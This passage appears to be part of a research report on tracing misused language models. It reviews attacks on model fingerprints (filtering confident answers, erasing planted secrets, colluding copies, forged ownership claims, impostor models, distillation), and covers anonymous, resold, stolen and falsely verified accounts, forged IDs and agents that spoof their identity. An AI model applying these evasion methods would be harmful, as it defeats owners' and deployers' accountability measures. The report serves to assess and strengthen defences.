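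A model usually gives a memorised answer with far more certainty than an ordinary one, so the host can avoid most of the harm its interference causes by interfering only when the model is unusually certain. A developer could plant the answer more weakly, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase it more easily.

ProFLingo and similar schemes use questions that look like gibberish, so a host can detect them with a small language model and refuse to answer. Some other schemes leak statistical traces of the fingerprint. One trains a model to watermark its answers on a particular subject, such as health, but about 35% of the texts that researchers generated from unrelated prompts also showed signs of the watermark. A host can learn part of the pattern from such texts and counteract it.

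The table gives the headline attack success rate for each scheme. Usefulness is the average score on four tests (instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia) as a share of the score without the attack.

| Scheme | Weakness attacked | Attack success rate | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Exact matching, overconfidence | 100% | Over 95% |
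| Chain & Hash | Exact matching, overconfidence | 100% | About 94% or more |
| Perinucleus | Exact matching, overconfidence | 100% | Over 95% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | Exact matching, overconfidence | 100% | 90% to 95% |
| FPEdit | Exact matching | 100% | About 90% |
| EditMF | Exact matching | 94% | Nearly all |
| MergePrint | Unnatural questions | 100% | Nearly all |
| RoFL | Unnatural questions | 100% | Nearly all |
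| ProFLingo | Unnatural questions | 100% | Nearly all |
| Domain-specific watermarks | Leaked statistics | 65% | 92% |

Some of the main reported success rates overstate how well the attacks work. When the owner accepted FPEdit's secret answer anywhere in the reply, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time and reduced the model's usefulness by about 10%. EditMF plants facts about invented novels in the model. When the owner of a Llama model tried four wordings of each question about them, the attack succeeded only about 70% of the time.

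In the earlier ten-question test, which requires three hits, a 94% attack success rate leaves the owner a 2% chance of recognising the model, while a 65% rate leaves a 74% chance, if the questions are independent. The attack on the watermark still weakened the evidence considerably, raising the probability that a typical answer's signal would arise by chance from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 20. But an owner can combine evidence from many answers, and Nasery and colleagues regard this approach as promising.

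They recommend that secret questions should look like ordinary ones, that planted answers should not stand out in the model's probabilities, and that verification should not depend on exact repetition. Fingerprints should also be independent of one another and impossible to discover by prompting the model. The advice about probabilities is difficult to follow, because it requires planting answers weakly, and fine-tuning erases weakly planted answers. The tests covered chat models of up to about 8 billion parameters and left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering.

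These attacks use the host's software to filter questions or alter replies, which hides the fingerprint but leaves it in the model's weights. Police who seized the host's computer could query the model without that software, and the planted answers would probably reappear.

### What a criminal would do instead

Nasery and colleagues assume that the host has no other model as good as the fingerprinted one. This is reasonable when the host is a company that has stolen a leading model. But a scammer can usually choose between several open-weight models of similar quality, and can evade fingerprinting with almost no effort by picking one without a planted fingerprint. Even if every developer began planting fingerprints now, nobody could add them to the copies people have already downloaded, so a scammer could use a slightly older model. Natural fingerprints are harder to avoid because every model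 has them, though someone must have recorded them first.

An adversary with several comparable models can also combine them. Usually only one has memorised the secret answer, so the others can be used to filter it out. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) presents two attacks in which several models produce each answer together, and reports that these attacks expose critical weaknesses in planted fingerprints.

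The tests also assume that the owner can query the suspect model, which is rarely possible when someone runs it at home. A scammer running a model at home has little reason to attack its fingerprint. The results therefore matter most for misuse through a public service, such as a website that sells access to a model with its refusals removed.

### Erasing the secret from the weights

*MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) permanently removes planted secrets by retraining the model. The adversary first trains it on questions paired with unrelated answers, which breaks memorised links between questions and answers, including the secret ones. They then train it on correctly matched pairs to repair the damage. The adversary doesn't need to know the secret questions or answers, or which part of the model stores them.

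With fewer than 1,000 training examples in total, the method reduced the verification rate from 100% to 0% in all nine combinations of three fingerprinting schemes and three 7-billion-parameter models. Ordinary fine-tuning removed fingerprints much less reliably. After training on 6,000 ordinary conversations, a Llama 2 model lost all its Chain & Hash answers but still gave all its Instructional Fingerprinting answers.

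Retraining did not always repair the model fully. Models with Instructional Fingerprinting ended with perplexity 50% to 115% higher than before the attack, so they predicted text noticeably worse. Models with the other two schemes ended with lower perplexity than before, probably because planting the fingerprint had damaged them and retraining undid some of that damage. Scores on practical tests fell only slightly.

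Zhang and colleagues also turned the erasure into a small add-on that an adversary can merge into other fingerprinted versions of the same base model. It removed the fingerprint completely in most cases, though 37.5% of one scheme's fingerprint answers survived. Like buying the radar detector in the earlier example, making the add-on only has to be done once, but one skilled person can do it for everyone who downloads the result, including people who couldn't make it themselves. Making it requires a copy of the base model without the fingerprint, and some adversaries who had that copy would use it instead.

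Retraining a model on a few hundred examples to erase its fingerprint should barely affect a comparison of weights. SELF, which compares weights, still identified Llama 2 after far heavier training.

### When holders of marked copies collude

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model made by Mistral, a French AI company, to Hugging Face. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), Mistral had given a business partner early access, and one of the partner's employees had made the model public. Giving each customer's copy its own fingerprint might have helped Mistral trace the leak.

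Customers can defeat such fingerprints by collaborating. If they ask all their copies each question and the answers differ, one copy may be giving a secret answer. They can then return the majority answer or refuse to reply.

In response, *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) proposes planting far more fingerprints and giving each one to a random selection of customers. Any small group of customers will then share some fingerprints, and their copies will behave the same way on those. The owner gives each customer a point for every detected fingerprint that their copy contains, and the customer with the most points is the most likely culprit.

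In one test, the researchers simulated 2,048 copies and 2,048 fingerprints, and gave each copy any particular fingerprint with probability 0.243. The expected number of fingerprints that three colluding copies share is:

2,048 × 0.243³ ≈ 29

If the colluders refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree, the owner still detects about 29 fingerprints. Each colluder's copy contains all of them, while an innocent customer's copy contains about seven of them by chance. The owner identified a colluder almost every time.

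The scheme requires each copy to hold about 500 fingerprints, more than earlier methods could plant without harming the model. The researchers' method, Perinucleus sampling, chooses answers that are unusual but still plausible, so learning them distorts the model less. They planted 24,576 fingerprints in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without a significant loss of ability. When they planted 8,192, more than 60% survived fine-tuning on Alpaca. A large supply is also useful because an owner should use each fingerprint for only one test, after which the host has seen the question and can block it.

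Larger groups of colluders are much harder to catch. For a group of K customers among N, the number of fingerprints that guarantees catching at least one of them with probability 1 − δ grows in proportion to:

2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹ × log(N/δ)

Going from three colluders to five multiplies the number of fingerprints needed by about 770, while doubling the number of customers barely changes it. The formula gives an upper limit, so fewer fingerprints may be enough in practice. The researchers also expect large groups to be rare, because running five copies makes every answer five times as expensive. That would deter a company with thin profit margins more than a criminal who needs only a few valuable answers. Colluders could avoid the expense by merging their copies into one, but the earlier formula for merging implies that the fingerprints the copies share would survive.

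The guarantee holds only if the colluders give any answer on which all their copies agree, but a host that suppresses suspiciously confident answers doesn't have to. Seven months later, the attacks by Nasery and colleagues defeated Perinucleus fingerprints 100% of the time while keeping over 95% of the model's usefulness. Planting more fingerprints doesn't help if one attack works on all of them. It can also make matters worse, since a model with 4,096 fingerprints used some of the secret answers noticeably often in ordinary text.

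### Schemes designed for an adversary

The schemes that have held up best compare the models' weights or internal calculations. Zhang and colleagues tested one of these, SELF, against an adversary who knew exactly how it worked and retrained Llama 2 to move its fingerprint away from the original. SELF counts a distance below 24 as a match, and the distance stayed below 17 even after the retraining had badly damaged the model's language ability. Rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers moved the fingerprint by less than 0.03.

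*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar test of TrFP, a fingerprint based on the path a model's internal calculations take as it processes a text. The attacker knew the whole procedure and trained the model to differ from the original on a set of sample texts while preserving its ability. The owner then tested the model with 200 private texts. Stronger attacks had only a limited effect on the similarity measured with these texts, so keeping them secret gave some protection even though the attacker knew the method.

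Another fingerprint is particularly relevant to misuse because it relies on the refusal training that criminals often want to remove. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) measure the difference between a model's internal responses to harmful and harmless requests. In two models with broken safety training, the similarity of this difference to that of the original model fell to about 0.5, compared with less than 0.1 between unrelated models. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some trace of refusal training remains after refusals are removed.

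KinGuard plants knowledge of invented families in a model, and identifying the model requires only its answers. Xu and colleagues tested whether the scheme would survive a host that garbles incoming questions, and it still worked every time after they deleted 10% of the characters. This attack is much weaker than the ones Nasery and colleagues used.

The designers of each scheme ran these tests themselves, and tests by rivals can give a very different impression. Xu and Sheng report that REEF, an older method that compares models' internal responses, identified the right model family in all 48 of their cases. Zhang and colleagues found that REEF often matched unrelated models. Both findings can be true because all 48 of Xu and Sheng's cases were real descendants of a known model, so their comparison couldn't reveal false matches. A register needs tests on both real descendants and unrelated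 models, since a false match could lead to an accusation against an innocent developer.

### Claiming somebody else's model

A dishonest developer can also cause false matches on purpose. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) describes how to do this for fingerprints based on inputs that a model gets wrong. The developer searches for inputs that make many independently trained models give the same wrong answer, then presents them as a fingerprint of their own model. A competitor's model that makes the same mistakes then looks like a copy.

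To guard against forgery, a developer can deposit a model and its fingerprint with a trusted third party, which records the date and rejects any claim to a model registered before the claimant's fingerprint. This stops someone from seeing a successful model and inventing a fingerprint to fit it, but an adversary could still register a fingerprint that matches almost anything and wait for other developers to release their models.

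Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, showed that fingerprints that compare two models' outputs on a set of test images can also be forged. They altered the images to make them abnormally easy, so that independent models would all classify them correctly with high confidence and therefore look alike. With one fingerprinting method and a collection of dog photographs, the average distance between independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. A second method resisted better, as the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the 0.095 for real copies.

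Their defence is to fix a target signature in advance and adjust the test images until the owner's model produces it. A suspect model then has to match that signature, not just resemble the owner's model. In their tests, this defeated every false claim, recognised every copy and never accused an independent model. These were image models, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such test inputs can still transfer to other models, though less easily. The hash in Chain & Hash is a related precaution for language models, since it stops a claimant from choosing answers that other models already give.

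The operators of a register could also test each new fingerprint on a range of unrelated models before accepting it, since a fingerprint that would match future models will probably match some existing ones too. Weight-based methods that use no test inputs, such as SELF, avoid the problem of rigged inputs. HuRef, an older weight-based method, does use inputs, and Zhang and colleagues demonstrated a false claim against it.

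### Passing one model off as another

An adversary may also want a model to be mistaken for a different one. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) studies a company that charges for a strong model but secretly runs a weaker, cheaper one. Customers can check by sending test questions and comparing the answers with the strong model's. The company responds by fine-tuning the weak model to imitate the strong one on that kind of question.

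The table shows how often three published tests accepted the impostor. The two middle columns cover three pairs of models, each pair from a single family, and the last column covers two pairs from different families. The tests accepted the genuine strong models 77% to 100% of the time.

| Test | Weak model before tuning | Tuned to imitate a larger relative | Tuned to imitate another family |
|---|---|---|---|
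| LLMmap, which asks questions that reveal identity | 4% to 12% | 76% to 95% | 0% to 6% |
| LLM-idiosyncrasies, which judges style | 7% to 29% | 59% to 71% | 95% to 97% |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares answers statistically | 7% to 43% | 23% to 60% | 7% to 33% |

The imitation was superficial. LLMmap identified the smallest Gemma model as its larger relative in 95% of tests, but the small model scored only 38% on a broad knowledge test, about the same as before the imitation. The larger model scored 59%.

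Zhang and colleagues also explain mathematically why narrow tests are easy to fool. They consider a single layer of each model and suppose that fine-tuning can correct the weak model's behaviour in r independent directions. The smallest average squared error the adversary can achieve on the test questions is then at most:

‖R‖² × (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + … + λ_d)

Here R is the difference between the two models' weights in that layer, and the λ values, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how much the questions vary in each direction. If the questions are similar, the later λ values are close to zero and so is the error. The researchers prove that small updates of this kind can't make the layers match on every possible input. A customer with unlimited questions could therefore detect the difference, but real customers pay for each question and ask only a few.

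A criminal could use the same technique to mislead an investigation, by tuning a model so that a quick test attributes it to another company. That company would then have to prove its innocence. Planted fingerprints may be even easier to forge once they leak, because anyone who knows a secret question and its answer can train another model to give that answer. After an owner reveals a fingerprint publicly, perhaps in court, a match on the same questions is poor evidence.

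Fingerprints based on weights are much harder to forge. When Zhang and colleagues tried to train Llama 2 so that its SELF fingerprint resembled Qwen2.5's, the fingerprint remained at a distance of about 53 from Qwen2.5's and only 6 from the original Llama 2's, even after training had made the model almost useless. An investigator who suspects a forgery therefore has good reason to ask for the weights before accusing anyone.

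### Distillation

In distillation, the adversary trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. The training data includes the teacher's planted answers only if the adversary happens to ask one of the secret questions that trigger them. The student's weights are also not derived from the teacher's, so comparing the two sets of weights doesn't reveal the link between the models.

Some published results on distilled models seem to contradict this, but the methods recognised the model each student started from and did not trace it to its teacher. The Chinese company DeepSeek made these students by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own R1 model. SELF matched three of them to the models they started from, with distances of less than 5. Xu and Sheng found similarities of 0.53 to 0.63 between one of them and most of the other Llama models they compared it with. A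 register that relied on these methods would list the student as a version of Qwen or Llama and miss that its new abilities came from R1.

The best-studied way to trace the teacher is to watermark its answers in advance. A common watermark uses a secret key to select a "green" list of words at each step and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from it. A student trained on the answers picks up a diluted form of the same preference. To test for it, the owner gives the student n different beginnings of texts and measures the average probability, g, that its next word is green. If a share γ of all words is green, the chance that an unrelated model would score at least as high is at most:

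p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Suppose that half of all words are green and the student chooses them 52% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, p is about 0.45, which is no evidence. With 10,000, it is about 0.0003. A faint trace can therefore be convincing if the owner can use enough prompts.

A stronger watermark leaves a clearer trace but makes the teacher's answers worse. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) improves this trade-off by concentrating on the green words that a student is most likely to learn. The method uses a stand-in model to estimate which words these are, because the owner doesn't know what the real student will be. On school mathematics problems, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods, the usual watermark gave a p-value of 0.09 and the new method gave 0.01. A p-value of 0.01 would justify a closer look at one suspect, but a register that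 screened thousands of models at that threshold would wrongly flag dozens.

A student can also learn the teacher's abilities without learning its watermark. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) points out that whether the watermark survives depends on which of the teacher's outputs the student learns to reproduce and which statistic the owner can later inspect, so a student's accuracy doesn't show whether the watermark is there. This kind of watermark also fails if the adversary runs an open-weight teacher privately, because the deployer normally adds it while the model is answering, and an adversary can leave it out.

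Methods that detect distillation without a watermark are less developed. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods often rely on watermarks. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes an alternative that examines the student's weights and chooses the most likely teacher from a list of candidates, without needing the teacher's weights or training data. Like SELF, it could help a site that hosts models, but not an investigator who can only query the model.

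Distillation costs more than the other ways to avoid a fingerprint because the adversary has to train a model and, if the teacher is closed, collect a large number of answers from it, often through networks of accounts. Somebody who only wants to avoid a planted fingerprint can download an unmarked model instead. Distillation is more useful to an adversary who wants some of a closed model's abilities in a model they can run privately. In the earlier choice model, distillation raises k, the share of the gain that the adversary keeps after evasion, and so weakens one of the main deterrents to self-hosting.

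## Anonymous, bought and borrowed accounts

Companies that distil a closed model spread their requests over many accounts, often under false names, because the deployer can ban any customer who seems to be collecting its model's answers. Someone planning a fraud or a break-in can do the same on a smaller scale. The deployer can log everything they ask, but it can connect those logs to a person only through the account's details.

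Account details identify the user only if they are true and describe the person giving the instructions. Forged and synthetic identities make them false. The details on a stolen, borrowed or resold account may be true, but somebody else is using it. One person can also open many accounts, so the deployer sees hundreds of small customers instead of one large, suspicious one.

### Thousands of accounts for three companies

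The largest published case involves Anthropic's Claude models, which the company does not sell in China. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
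|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial versions of politically sensitive answers | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

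The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would not look odd for one busy customer. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts with one another. It looked at network addresses and metadata (technical information sent with each request), and other companies reported seeing the same actors on their own services. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests with coordinated timing. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but in Anthropic's example, variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

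The companies bought access from proxy services, which use their own accounts to pass customers' requests to Claude. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic does not say how quickly this happened, but it reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, so the buyers could at least change their plans quickly.

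All of these figures come from Anthropic, which published no account records or error rates that an outsider could check and did not name the partners who supported its conclusions. It also used the findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy it already favoured. A White House memo in April made a similar accusation about "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", but this is weak confirmation, since the government may have relied on the companies' reports.

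It is also unclear how many of the 24,000 accounts belonged to the 20,000-account network, or how much of that network's business was distillation. Qian argues in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that Anthropic and the White House both misunderstood the proxies, which serve a far larger market of students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. If that is right, a network of 20,000 accounts is more like a wholesaler with many customers than a cover for one company, and it would keep operating if that company were banned.

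### Resellers

Chinese developers call these proxies "transfer stations". A customer changes one setting in their software so that it contacts the reseller's server instead of Anthropic's, then pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Anthropic sees the reseller's network address and one of the reseller's accounts, so only the reseller can tell which customer sent a request.

According to Qian, resellers are supplied by separate businesses that register accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers for the sign-up check, or arrange foreign payment cards. Few operators do all of this themselves, so closing one leaves the rest intact, and a replacement proxy can be running within hours. The trade is fairly open. An occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic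 Gray Market*).

Resellers typically charge one yuan for usage that costs a dollar from Anthropic, a discount of about 86%. They keep prices low by collecting the $5 credit that Anthropic gives new accounts, buying at educational or corporate discounts, reselling other people's unused allowances, or dividing a $200 monthly subscription among several customers. Some accounts come from people who paid with stolen cards. Chinese developers told Qian that resellers make their real profit from selling customers' conversations, which other companies can use to train models, but nobody has verified how common this is.

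In the earlier choice model, c is the burden of evasion. For someone who buys from a reseller, the money part of c can be negative, because anonymous access is cheaper than an account in their own name. The other part of c is the risk of exposure. The reseller can read everything the buyer sends, and Qian reports warnings that resellers could use it for fraud or blackmail.

This market is as large as it is partly because Anthropic's strict enforcement has made direct access harder. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that people in China can generally use ChatGPT with a virtual private network (which hides their location), a foreign phone number and an international payment method. Claude users who take the same precautions often complain of sudden suspensions, and many instead buy accounts through intermediaries on the shopping site Taobao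 or the messaging service Telegram. Anthropic cannot see these intermediaries' customers.

### Whether resellers deliver the advertised model

A reseller can send a customer's request to a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched the published code behind research papers and identified 17 resellers, which 187 papers had used. They tested three of the resellers on eight models each. In 11 of the 24 cases, the advertised name didn't match the result from LLMmap, the test described earlier that identifies a model by asking it questions. For example, the model that two resellers sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

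The test is fairly reliable when nobody is trying to fool it. On services that the researchers set up, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones and missed 5% of the dishonest ones. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false positive on average. But four of the 11 mismatches involved a larger or newer model than the one advertised, so not every mismatch means the customer got something worse.

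Even when resellers supply the advertised model, it can perform worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers, although LLMmap recognised it every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The resold model may also be less useful to a buyer with harmful aims. Under one jailbreak, it scored 0.90 out of 1 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers.

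*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested more recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, at 20 resellers. For each model, the study used 25 questions that the model could answer but cheaper models tended to miss, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave significantly different results from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. The worst reseller answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, while Anthropic's own service answered all of them correctly.

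The difference between cheap and expensive resellers could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Zhang and colleagues found that price did not predict quality. A single check is also unreliable. When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model had changed from suspicious to normal or the reverse. The test also misses resellers that swap the model in only some requests. In a simulation where the reseller replaced Astra with Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, in a quarter of requests, the test flagged the swap only 4% of the time.

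Five of the resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, and Wu and colleagues could confirm that one of them billed for the extra tokens. Their study excluded resellers that required cryptocurrency or had no English website, though somebody hiding from the police would probably prefer those.

Buying from a reseller therefore tends to lower k, the share of the gain that survives evasion, but unpredictably. Someone who needs the best model for a difficult intrusion risks getting a weaker one. A scammer who wants fluent emails may not notice the substitution and can try another reseller if the emails are poor.

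### Stolen accounts and keys

A thief can skip sign-up by using somebody else's account or API key. The deployer then logs the thief's requests under the owner's name and charges the owner for them. Programmers sometimes leave keys where others can find them. Wu and colleagues cite research on keys leaked in mobile app traffic. They also cite a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to models, that could expose the keys it manages.

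A stolen key costs its user little, but an owner who notices a strange bill can cancel it. With a stolen payment card, the reseller or account merchant instead pays for a new account, so the name on the account may be invented while the payment record points to the card's owner. Qian could not establish how many of the resellers' accounts were paid for with stolen cards.

### Who has to show an ID

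In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian describes Claude as the first major consumer AI service to check identity so thoroughly. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to verify their identity when they access certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. Anthropic does not list the capabilities. Someone acting for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

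The document has to be the physical original, so Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. Persona, an identity-checking company, collects and stores the images. Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, and will disclose them if the law requires it.

It is hard to tell how many people this affects. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the requirement entered the privacy policy on 8 July. A spokesperson said that it applied only to a small subset of users, whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. Anthropic's help page describes wider uses, but most users evidently never see the check. Qian, who had written about the resale market by name, could still use Claude in mainland China through a connection in Singapore without triggering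 it.

Anthropic has a separate check for users it suspects of being under 18. *Age assurance on Claude* explains that they can take a selfie, without showing an ID document, and have another company, Yoti, estimate their age from it. A user who passes this way has shown that they look like an adult but has not given a name.

Passing the identity check does not guarantee access. Another version of *Identity verification on Claude* says Anthropic may ban a user after verification for reasons that include opening the account from an unsupported location. In October, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints about bans from people who had verified with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), and Anthropic had not confirmed that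 nationality was the reason. If it was, the check gives some honest people a motive to buy an account in another name.

### Forged documents and invented people

Before generative AI, a good fake passport image could take a skilled forger a week. Yuriy Nazarenko automated the work with a website called OnlyFake, which sold images of fake IDs for $15 each and made more than $1 million. Cox (2026) reports in *An AI Fraud Kingpin's Confessions* that the site could show the document lying on a sofa or carpet, as if its owner had just photographed it. Such an image might satisfy a website that requires only a photo of an ID. If the website also requires a live selfie, the user needs a face that matches the ID.

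More expensive products combine real and invented details into a fictional person. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that these synthetic identities cost as little as $200 on dark-web markets and can pass know-your-customer checks, though they may not pass every company's. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, reports that users of Chinese-language forums complain about the quality of AI-generated documents for Claude's identity checks and warn that the sites selling them may collect customers' photos.

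Antipov also cites figures from Persona, which analysed more than 27 million selfies that companies in various industries had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026. In 86.2% of these cases, somebody had presented a fake image or another imitation to the camera, and 76.5% of the attempts used no AI-generated images. Crude tricks are evidently still common among people who get caught. The figures exclude successful forgeries, because Persona would have counted the people who used them as genuine customers.

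### Real people who sell their verification

The most reliable way to pass a live identity check is to use a real person with a real document. The company correctly establishes who opened the account, but that person then hands it to someone else. In terms of the identity binding described earlier, the deployer has authenticated a legal identity but linked it to someone else's actions. Better detection of fake documents does not help, because the document and the face are real.

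Antipov's article of 26 November 2026, which relies on two other outlets, reports that Chinese sellers were offering Claude accounts registered to Indonesians. The Hong Kong news site HK01 found advertisements for these accounts at 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $50 to $340), depending on the subscription, with no guarantee against later bans. The Indonesian site Tirto.id described a viral post on the Chinese social network RedNote by a user who claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra and offered villagers cash to verify themselves in person.

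The village story therefore goes back to a social media post whose author may have been advertising a service. Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis dan Jasa KYC Claude* (2026), an Indonesian blog post of 9 November, discusses similar claims on X and notes that neither Anthropic nor the police had confirmed them. Antipov likewise reports no independent confirmation of a completed deal. The advertisements are better evidence, but they show only that sellers offered such accounts, not that the accounts worked.

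Qian reports, based on informal conversations and desk research, that agents recruit people in Africa and Latin America to pass checks for AI accounts. The practice is plausible because there is a documented precedent for people selling their verification. Worldcoin scans people's irises to prove that they are human, and merchants obtained scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30.

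### The price of an account that works

A buyer cares less about the price of an account than about how long it works before the deployer bans it. If an account costs P, a share f of purchased accounts works at all, and a working one lasts T days on average, each day of use costs:

P ÷ (f × T)

The prices in the table come from Antipov and Fadilpašić. Neither they nor the sellers give survival times, so the table shows three possible lifetimes, with half of the accounts assumed to work. It also counts only one account per synthetic identity, which overstates the cost per account if a buyer uses the identity at several companies.

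| What the buyer purchases | Price | Lasts 2 days | Lasts 10 days | Lasts 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest Indonesian account | $50 | $50 a day | $10 a day | $1.67 a day |
| Synthetic identity | $200 | $200 a day | $40 a day | $6.67 a day |
| Dearest Indonesian account | $340 | $340 a day | $68 a day | $11.33 a day |

The price of an Indonesian account probably includes a subscription that an honest customer would also have to buy, so the extra cost of anonymity is lower than these figures.

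In the earlier worked example, evasion was no longer profitable once it cost more than $7,000 per offence. Suppose an offence requires ten accounts at a time for 30 days, or 300 account-days, and the offender buys the cheapest accounts, at $100 each. If accounts last ten days, evasion costs $3,000 and the offender goes ahead. If they last two days, it costs $15,000 and the offender gives up. The break-even lifetime is about 4.3 days. Halving the time a deployer takes to find and ban bad accounts therefore raises the cost of evasion as much as doubling the price of each account.

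This works much less well against someone who needs only one account at a time. Even if each account lasted only two days, they would spend $1,500, well below the amount at which evasion stops being worthwhile. It also works less well against a rich company. If each of the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's report had cost $50, the total would have been $1.2 million, or about 7.5 cents per exchange, which a company training a competitive model could easily afford.

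### Casual abusers and remaining traces

Defenders of identity checks can still argue that most people will not buy a stranger's account to do something mildly harmful, and that those who do will leave evidence. The first claim is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. The forum complaints about poor forgeries and sudden suspensions show that evasion is a nuisance, but they come from people who kept trying, and nobody has counted those who gave up. Most of the people complaining also wanted ordinary access to a product that Anthropic would not sell them, so their persistence may be a poor guide to how hard a casual abuser would try.

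There is better evidence that users leave traces. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers even though they had hidden behind a proxy service. Qian describes how Clio, an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across many conversations, identified a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. Anthropic then banned the accounts. Police also arrested a supplier, Nazarenko, who pleaded guilty and spent a year in prison.

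| How the user got access | Name on the account | What an investigator could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Opened many accounts | Various, often invented | Shared payment methods, timing and similar prompts |
| Bought from a reseller | The reseller's or its supplier's | The reseller's logs and payment records |
| Stole an account or key | The victim's | Login addresses and the victim's complaint |
| Forged or invented an identity | A stranger's or nobody's | The selfie, and whoever sold the identity |
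| Paid a real person | The person who verified | That person's dealings with the buyer or an agent |

Each of these leads has a weakness. Linking accounts by their behaviour works best on large operations, because a small number of requests forms less of a pattern. Qian notes that an attacker could divide one harmful question into innocent parts and send each from a different account. Resellers may hold complete logs of what their customers asked, but 15 of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified were run by individuals who did not disclose their identities, and four had closed by the time the study appeared. Records can also disappear quickly. After a journalist exposed OnlyFake in 2024, Nazarenko panicked and destroyed his laptop and emails.

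An account bought from a real person can make things worse by pointing to somebody who did little or nothing wrong. If the Indonesian reports are true, Persona holds images of a genuine ID and a matching selfie from a villager who may never have used Claude. Police who trace the account to that villager may learn only that a man on a motorcycle paid cash. Qian warns that the same faces could later be used to open fraudulent bank accounts, for which the villagers would be held responsible.

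## Agents that conceal or misstate who they are

A deployer that checks its customers' identities usually doesn't share the results with the shops, banks or forums that their agents visit. Those sites have to judge each visitor from the information that arrives with its requests. An agent can announce itself with a name, a network address or a cryptographic signature, but a dishonest one can copy somebody else's announcement or imitate an ordinary person's browser.

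### Names, addresses and signatures

When a program requests a web page, it normally sends a line of text called a user-agent string, which gives the program's name and version. Whoever writes the software chooses this text, and the website can't check it. A scammer can make an agent send the same string as Google's Chrome browser or a reputable company's agent. The string is still useful for sorting visitors who have no reason to lie.

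Some deployers also publish the network addresses their agents connect from, so that a website can check whether a request naming a deployer comes from a listed address. A listed address is hard to fake, because the website replies to the address on the request, and an impostor elsewhere would not receive the reply. The check becomes unreliable if the deployer forgets to update the list or shares its addresses with other customers of the same cloud company. It doesn't work for an agent inside the user's own browser, because its requests come from the user's own network address.

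Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing each request an agent sends to a website. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for many websites, began promoting it in 2025. The agent's deployer creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its own website. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a short text that includes the address of the site it is visiting, the current time and an expiry time. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. Unless the private key has leaked, a valid signature means the request came from whoever controls the deployer's web address.

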